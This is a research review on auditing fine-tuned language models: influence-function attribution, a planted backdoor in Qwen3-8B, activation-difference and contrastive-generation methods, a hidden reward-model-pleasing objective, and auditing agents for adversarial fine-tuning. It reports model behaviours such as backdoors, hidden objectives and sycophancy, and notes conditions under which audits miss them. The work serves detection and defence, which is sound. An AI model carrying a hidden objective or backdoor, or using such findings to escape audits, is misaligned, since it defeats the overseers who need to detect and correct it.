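Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC results support the first two explanations, since exact differentiation predicted data-removal effects that EK-FAC and TRAK had missed. However, MAGIC was predicting the loss on exam questions, which doesn't test the third explanation.

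However, an influence function counts a change in the weights only to the extent that the change affects f, so that objection applies mainly when f is a poor measure of the behaviour.

Li and colleagues concluded that the field needed alternatives to influence functions. Later papers take one alternative from their work, a method that compares the model's final-layer activations at the last token of each text. This method has not proved reliable either, and it did poorly in every set-up of the experiment with fictional facts. Li and colleagues later developed RepT, which combines activations with gradients.

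### The score depends on the question

Even exact scores can disagree if they answer different questions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define an example's influence as

average of [B(changed model) − B(original model)]

where B is the measure of behaviour. The result depends on B, on what we do to the example (remove it or give it more weight, for instance), and on how we get the changed model. Gradient similarity assumes one extra training step, influence functions assume that the finished model settles into a new nearby minimum, and a retraining test starts again from the beginning.

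The researchers showed that these choices matter even without approximation errors. They used a small image classifier with a single minimum, for which they could calculate the effects accurately. The ranking for one training step was almost unrelated to the ranking for a new minimum, so two methods can produce completely different rankings even when each correctly calculates what it is meant to measure.

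The choice of B mattered most in Li and colleagues' experiments with language models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions and planted a backdoor that made the model give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. Other examples had the same triggers in different contexts but with correct answers, so a method couldn't succeed just by finding the trigger. The trained model gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of the prompts meant to activate the backdoor.

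The researchers tried four measures of behaviour: the average loss over the whole response, the loss on the explanation alone, the answer token's logit (the raw score the model converts into a probability), and the margin between this logit and the strongest alternative's. The table shows how well each combination ranked the poisoned examples above the others, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. A random ranking scored 0.105.

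| Method | Whole response | Explanation | Answer logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |

Three of the four methods did slightly worse than chance when they used the loss on the whole response, which is closest to the usual choice. TracIn with the answer logit did very well, and retraining confirmed its ranking. When Li and colleagues removed the top tenth of the examples, the backdoor's success rate fell to about 5%, with little change in the model's accuracy on ordinary questions.

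In another experiment, where some training examples had wrong answers and others had explanations that didn't match the question, the best measure depended on the type of error. The answer logit and margin worked well for detecting wrong answers (0.64 to 0.94), but the explanation loss did not (0.11 to 0.13). For mismatched explanations, gradient similarity scored 0.596 with the explanation loss and only 0.242 with the answer margin.

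This is encouraging for an auditor who can identify the exact token that shows the behaviour. Flattery or a political lean may affect a whole answer, with no obvious equivalent of the answer logit. An auditor without labelled examples also couldn't have known in advance that TracIn would work and LESS would not.

### Removing a property and looking for it

Planted examples leave open whether influence functions can find what a model learned from ordinary text. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, designed a controlled test of this:

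1. Find every sentence in a corpus that has a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another without those sentences.
3. Keep the test questions that the first model answers correctly and the second doesn't.
4. For each of these questions, rank sentences from the full corpus by influence, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

Step 3 checks whether the model's ability depended on the removed sentences. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 125 or 356 million parameters from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. This was pretraining, so the results apply only indirectly to fine-tuning.

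Each grammar question was a pair of sentences, one correct and one not, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The model answered correctly if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. The other grammatical properties were the use of words like "anymore" that need a negative context, which quantifiers can follow "There are" ("There are few cars" but not "There are all cars"), and the word order in questions like "Which girls ran?"

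The researchers compared TrackStar, K-FAC and GradSim, a form of gradient similarity that ignores curvature. They ranked sentences by their influence on the correct member of the pair minus their influence on the incorrect one. The table gives the results for the larger model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The last four columns show the percentage of the top ten sentences that have the property.

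| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, sentences removed | Questions kept | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0 | 49.9 | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 | 100 |
| Words like "anymore" | 86.0 | 54.0 | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 | Below K-FAC |
| "There are few" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 | Below K-FAC |
| Word order in questions | 58.7 | 44.5 | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 | Similar to K-FAC |

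K-FAC was the best influence method for all four properties, so modelling the curvature more accurately seems to help. BM25's perfect score for reflexive pronouns is less impressive than it looks, because word matching was bound to find the sentences to remove. The researchers had identified those sentences by searching for such pronouns, and the two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun.

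Some of K-FAC's apparent misses may also be labelling errors. When the researchers checked the word-order filter by hand, only 62% of the sentences it selected had the property, and it found only 62% of all the sentences with the property.

Influence methods did worse on facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital. A sentence counted as a hit if it mentioned both parts of the fact, and the best results were 35% on the general corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. Facts are also hard to isolate. Removing the sentences that mentioned both parts, along with many that mentioned only one, lowered the Wikipedia model's share of known facts only slightly, from 20.5% to 17.3%.

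Many of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for the Wikipedia facts were poor matches. About 66% mentioned only one part of the fact, and 22% were fragments without a finite verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame the fragments' high ranking on scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text. LESS and TrackStar also scale gradients this way.

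Shortcuts in the calculation can matter as much as the choice of method. When Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC scores computed from compressed gradients with scores computed for many queries in one pass, the rank correlations were between 0.20 and 0.75. They used only 16 queries per property, and the share of relevant sentences in the top ten differed much less than these correlations might suggest.

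### Influential sentences without the property

A sentence can matter without having the property the researchers were looking for. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the apparent misses for grammar contained such partial evidence. They didn't retrain without these sentences, so they couldn't show that the sentences had any effect.

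Dai and colleagues ran that test, though with very small models of about 67 million parameters. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used EK-FAC to rank the sentences in a Wikipedia corpus, then set aside those that directly showed the phenomenon. They removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model from scratch.

Accuracy fell further than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every phenomenon and in all five models tested. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 had less effect, as did removing 60,000 sentences that directly showed the phenomenon, for the five phenomena with enough of them.

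The effect was also fairly specific. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but removing sentences selected for another phenomenon lowered it by only 0.3. This is some of the best evidence that influence functions can find relevant examples that a reader would miss. It also means Sindlinger and colleagues' percentages probably understate how many of the highest-ranked sentences matter.

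Neither result shows that individual scores are accurate. Dai and colleagues removed a very large group of sentences, and a ranking can be right about 60,000 sentences on average but wrong about many of them. Grammar may also suit these methods because the researchers could measure it with short sentence pairs. Sindlinger and colleagues found that for reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore", ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked much worse than using the pair. An auditor studying a behaviour in long answers may not have such a precise contrast.

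### Do different methods agree?

An auditor who can't afford to retrain the model might look for reassurance in agreement between several methods. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods that use gradients, the model's internal states, a separate embedding model or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets with LoRA, then scored 1,000 random examples for each combination.

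Methods that used different kinds of information rarely agreed. The researchers also tested how often one method's scores predicted which of two examples another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Among methods of different kinds, only word matching and embeddings predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy.

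Even two similar gradient methods disagreed on broad SFT data, predicting each other's choices with only 56% accuracy, 11 to 20 points lower than on the other datasets. One method used the optimiser's scaling, as LESS does, and the other used an approximate inverse Hessian. Auditors also need the most help with broad SFT data, because its examples teach many habits at once.

The disagreement doesn't show which method is right, because Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain without the examples that each method ranked highest. When they read some of the closest matches, they found that word matching often picked up instructions and persona templates that recur throughout a dataset. Methods based on gradients, activations or embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the assistant describes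 its own limits, so the match could be useful or misleading depending on the behaviour being audited.

The *DATE-LM* benchmark tests attribution methods on choosing useful training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best on all three tasks, and simpler approaches such as LLM-based classifiers sometimes matched or beat attribution.

Small changes to the tests also affected the results. In one test, the designers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Attribution methods did substantially worse when the ordinary data also included harmful requests with safe refusals. Real fine-tuning datasets often contain such refusals, so results from the easier version are probably too optimistic. In the fact-tracing test, the designers planted false facts, partly to make word matching less effective. This may help explain why BM25 beats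 influence methods on some benchmarks and loses on others.

### The largest models tested by retraining

The largest published removal tests of gradient-based scores seem to use models of about 8 billion parameters, although larger tests may exist. Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B in their backdoor experiment, and Pan and colleagues had earlier removed unsafe examples from the training data of Llama-3-8B. Both studies looked for planted examples, and their successful methods used gradient similarity without an inverse Hessian. Rosser and Lee, and separately Paulo and colleagues, ran removal tests of EK-FAC on 7-billion-parameter models and got weaker results. Xia and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on examples chosen with LESS, but to teach useful skills rather than to remove a behaviour.

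For larger models, researchers have mostly checked influence scores against other calculations. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models of up to 52 billion parameters. They showed that its estimates were competitive with those of slower iterative methods. Heo and colleagues compared their compressed scores for a 32-billion-parameter model with EK-FAC's. These comparisons show that a shortcut gives nearly the same scores as a calculation that needs more compute, but both could fail to predict the effect of retraining the model on different data.

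Researchers also judge influence scores by whether the highest-ranked texts look relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues that applied EK-FAC to models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. As the grammar experiments show, the other highly ranked documents could still have mattered, but only retraining could establish whether they did.

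Earlier studies found that influence scores picked up more abstract similarities between texts in larger models, which is some reason to expect the scores to become more meaningful as models grow. But a text's relevance to the subject doesn't show that removing it would change the model's behaviour. For a 70-billion-parameter model, a high influence score is best treated as a reason to examine the example. A developer who is already fine-tuning such a model could test the scores by comparing training runs that leave out the flagged examples with runs that leave out an equal number of random ones, using several seeds for each.

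## What can be learned from the trained model when the data are missing?

Attribution methods require the dataset, but developers often release a model's weights and keep the fine-tuning data private. If the model from before fine-tuning is also available, an auditor can compare the two models for hints about which behaviours to test.

### Reading the difference in activations

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with that subject, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through the model before and after fine-tuning and recorded the activations at the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

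δⱼ = average over texts of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

Averaging removes most of what is specific to each text and leaves the shift, δ, that fine-tuning adds everywhere. To put δ into words, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever it has just seen, and recorded the tokens the model predicted. They also added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests. With this addition, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

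The researchers tested this on 33 models with known peculiarities, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become misaligned after training on bad advice, six played a game with a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from number sequences. As the auditor, GPT-5 tried to describe what each model had been trained to do, and another language model graded its descriptions.

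| What the auditor had | Broad objective identified (% of models) | Detailed description (% of models) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation readings and 5 prompts to both models | 91 | 30 |
| Activation readings only | 82 | 24 |
| 50 prompts to both models, no readings | 39 | 1 |

The readings alone revealed the love of cats, which nobody could have found by reading the number sequences. The readings were less informative about misalignment. For the six models trained on bad advice, naming the subject, such as medicine, counted as identifying the broad objective. But from the readings alone, the auditor reliably noticed a problem with the advice or the model's behaviour in only three of the six.

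### Why the trace forms and when it fades

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking-related text slightly more likely in every context. To test this in three small models, they replaced the part of each activation along δ with the original model's value. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests that the shift had made those predictions worse.

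A constant shift towards baking is less useful when some of the training data cover other topics, so the researchers mixed web text into the 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 the auditor's average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower. However, the models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker trace.

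Ordinary chat fine-tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The method therefore works best on narrow datasets, whose subject would usually be obvious to anyone who could read them.

### Does the result depend on how the test model was made?

Researchers usually test auditing methods on "model organisms", models that they have deliberately given a known habit. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the training method affects how easy a habit is to find. They gave 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models one of three habits: believing false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. This made it unlikely that a habit was easier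 to find in some models because they had learned it better.

The differences were still large. One auditing tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It usually did worst, or nearly worst, when the researchers had built the habit into part of OLMo's original DPO data instead of adding a separate round of training.

Habits were even harder to find in "student" models, which had learned them from another model's answers. The oracle identified the habit 16.3% of the time in students, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. The rate was 5.6% for students whose teacher had learned its habit through DPO. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that specially written training data have an unnatural style that makes a habit easier to detect, whereas students learn the habit from otherwise ordinary answers. Developers also train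 models on other models' answers, as OpenAI did when the goblin habit spread, so the harder case may be more realistic.

Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using the oracle, it made the habit harder to find in two, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. This differs from Minder and colleagues' result, perhaps because their mixed models had learned the false facts less well. The two teams also used different data and somewhat different ways of reading the activations, so the disagreement isn't settled.

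We can't use these experiments to estimate how often an audit of a large assistant would succeed, because the models were so small and their habits harmless. The experiments do suggest that the 91% success rate is specific to how those 33 models were trained.

### Generating text that the fine-tuned model prefers

An auditor can also compare what the two models predict. Isonuma and Titov (2025), in *What's New in My Data?*, generate text that the fine-tuned model finds much more probable than the original model does. They designed the method for confidential data, such as patient records, that even a model's developers may not be allowed to read. The score of a text x is

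s(x) = log Pr(x | fine-tuned model) − log Pr(x | original model)

Suppose both models give "the" a probability of 20% as the next word, but fine-tuning has raised the probability of a Finnish word from 0.1% to 2%. The score is 0 for "the" and about 3 for the Finnish word, so the method favours the Finnish word even though it is less likely. To avoid gibberish, the method excludes any token that is less than 1% as likely as the top choice under the fine-tuned model.

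This method tends to keep producing the same kind of text. In a second, iterative version, the researchers train the original model on each generated text before generating the next one. That kind of text then becomes likely under the original model too, so the next text has to differ in some other way from what is likely under both models.

They tested both versions on OpenLLaMA-3B and Falcon-RW-1B. Each fine-tuning dataset had 100,000 examples, mostly ordinary text. The new material was text in ten languages or ten programming languages, each making up 1% of the data, or toxic text about ten groups of people, with only ten examples per group. For each type of new material, the table shows the percentage of 100 generated texts that contained it, then how many of the ten languages or groups appeared, averaged over four runs.

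| Model and new material | Ordinary sampling | Contrastive | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA, languages | 28%, 6.5 kinds | 99%, 5.5 | 18%, 8.2 |
| OpenLLaMA, code | 56%, 9.0 | 31%, 5.3 | 28%, 9.7 |
| OpenLLaMA, toxic text | 33%, 9.3 | 78%, 7.5 | 35%, 8.3 |
| Falcon, languages | 1%, 1.2 | 53%, 4.3 | 14%, 5.5 |
| Falcon, code | 6%, 2.5 | 92%, 6.2 | 42%, 9.0 |
| Falcon, toxic text | 12%, 5.5 | 36%, 7.5 | 9%, 6.5 |

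The contrast helped a lot with Falcon, but ordinary sampling from OpenLLaMA sometimes found more. A third of OpenLLaMA's ordinary samples counted as toxic, although toxic text made up only 0.1% of its fine-tuning data. This result is hard to interpret because some of the toxicity may have come from pretraining, and the experiment has no samples from the original model to compare with.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use a similar contrast to recover specific facts. They choose each token using

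(1 + β) log Pr(token | fine-tuned model) − β log Pr(token | original model)

with β = 1, and start from an empty text or a single word such as "The". They tested this on 20 of the false-fact models, covering five subjects and four starting models. For 16 of them, the generated texts revealed at least two specific details from the training documents, such as a drug's name or a vote count. The activation method, judged in the same way, mostly gave only the general subject. The new method also needs less access, because it uses the models' next-token probabilities and never looks at their weights or activations.

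It also turned up an invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had meant to teach the model about. She appeared in the generated texts on all five subjects, as a cake researcher in one set and the chair of a drug-approval committee in another. Claude Sonnet had written the training documents and kept reusing the character. An auditor could use a clue like this to identify the model that wrote the data, and that model's identity was the important fact in the case of OLMo 3's sycophancy.

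But the generated texts don't show how common something was in the data. Rodriguez appeared in 56% of the drug-approval documents and in 48% of the texts generated from the models trained on them. She appeared in only 0.5% of the baking documents, but in 49% of the corresponding generated texts.

### Selecting public texts that match the change in weights

If fine-tuning has changed the weights only slightly, the contrastive score is approximately

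s(x) ≈ (θ_after − θ_before) · ∇ log Pr(x | θ_before)

where θ stands for the weights. Isonuma and Titov point out that this is also an objective used in dataset distillation. A text scores highly if training on it would move the original model in the direction that fine-tuning actually moved it.

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to select existing texts from a public collection. The researchers add one text at a time, taking account of those already chosen, so that the combined gradient points in the right direction. Taking the texts with the highest individual scores works badly because many of them are nearly alike. The researchers also calculate gradients at points between the two models, as a rough substitute for the missing checkpoints.

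In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model to sort news into four topics. They had it label 10,000 Wikipedia passages, selected 1,000, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. The copy classified 80% of news articles correctly, compared with 66% after training on random passages and 88% after training on the real data. Training on the passages with the highest individual scores gave only 48%.

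The method also worked on Llama-3.2-3B, which the researchers had fine-tuned on web documents. Training on the selected texts gave a perplexity of 2.3 on similar documents, compared with 3.3 for random texts and 2.0 for the real data.

Yet the selected texts hardly resembled the real data any more than random ones did. In the Llama experiment, the distance in meaning from the real data was 1.329 for the selected texts and 1.331 for random ones. In the news experiment, the distances were 1.07 and 1.11, and replacing all the selected texts with real ones reduced the distance to 0.685. Like the single synthetic point that reproduced training on three real ones, the selected texts could be useful for training a substitute model, but reading them would tell an auditor little about what the originals said.

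Sometimes a model repeats its training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Many of the examples it generated were nearly identical to ones in its SFT data. On most benchmarks, an OLMo 2 7B model trained on about 930,000 examples generated this way matched one trained on the original data. Neither these researchers nor Morris and colleagues checked whether the new model also acquired the original model's unintended habits.

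### Searching for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a more difficult test at Anthropic in 2025. Teams of researchers had to discover a model's hidden objective, which was to please reward models. The model had been trained to believe 52 false claims about the reward models used in training, such as that they prefer recipes with chocolate even when chocolate makes no sense in the dish. Some teams discovered the objective, using tools that included SAE features, but not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

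In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) looked for the 52 claims in a replication based on Llama 3.3 70B. Their method runs ordinary text through the model before and after fine-tuning and lists the tokens whose raw scores rose most at each position. It then finds the tokens that appear most often across the lists. The researchers recommend listing 100 tokens at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts.

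The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the claims. They included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements. The results also depended on the choice of text. With Spanish text, the method found colour words, which matched a claim about colours in Spanish answers.

This is impressive for a single pass over unrelated text, but a token gives only the subject of a claim. "Chocolate" doesn't show whether the model adds chocolate to recipes or avoids it. Kocher and colleagues also already had the list of claims. They counted "Tech" as a match for a claim that reward models give higher scores to answers that urge users to follow technological progress. An auditor without the list would have had to think of several behaviours each word could refer to and test them all.

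In experiments with models trained on false facts mixed with web text, the method found more relevant tokens and led to better descriptions than the activation method. This held at every mixture tested, up to two parts web text to one part fine-tuning data. A trace that seems to have disappeared from the activations may therefore still show in the predictions.

### What access to the dataset adds

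Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured how much an automated auditor gains from seeing the data. They were interested in companies that let customers fine-tune their models and need to know whether a customer has made one unsafe. Their auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4, gives each fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10. It has six tools:

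- viewing individual training examples
- getting a summary of the whole dataset
- sending prompts to the model from before and after fine-tuning
- running a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests
- running the benchmark with requests adapted to patterns in the dataset
- writing and running Python code

The researchers tested it on eight harmful and five harmless fine-tuned versions of OpenAI models, with 20 separate audits of each. The table shows how many audits of harmful models correctly flagged the model when the threshold allowed false alarms in at most 1% of audits of harmless models. The AUC measures performance across all thresholds, and 0.5 is chance.

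| Tools available | Detection rate (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to both models | 1.4 | 0.563 |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4 | 0.761 |
| Training examples | 23.1 | 0.849 |
| Examples and prompts | 20.3 | 0.788 |
| Examples, prompts and adapted benchmark | 47.7 | 0.865 |
| The same, plus dataset summary | 4.2 | 0.811 |
| All six tools | 56.2 | 0.811 |

The detection rates are less precise than they look. There were only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. With all six tools, allowing no false alarms would have cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. The large difference between the last two rows also disappears at a false-alarm rate of 5%, where both configurations have detection rates of about 60%.

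The AUC is a steadier measure, and it shows that the training examples were much more useful than prompts alone. Many of the harmful models seemed fairly safe when asked standard questions. The examples helped the auditor work out which questions would reveal the problem, and it could then ask the model those questions.

Combining several audits also helped. A second auditor that reviewed ten audits, which had used only training examples and prompts, detected 49.4% of the harmful cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

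Some of the false alarms had a real basis. For example, training on harmless data in Kashmiri made one model slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests. The auditor was right to notice this, but a high risk score for that model counted as a mistake in the test.

Detection was lowest for subliminal learning, where the training examples give few clues about what to ask. Egler and colleagues expect that access to the model's internal states would improve their auditor. Such access might be especially useful in these cases, since activation differences revealed the love of cats without any prompts. However, that result came from only one model with a simple preference.
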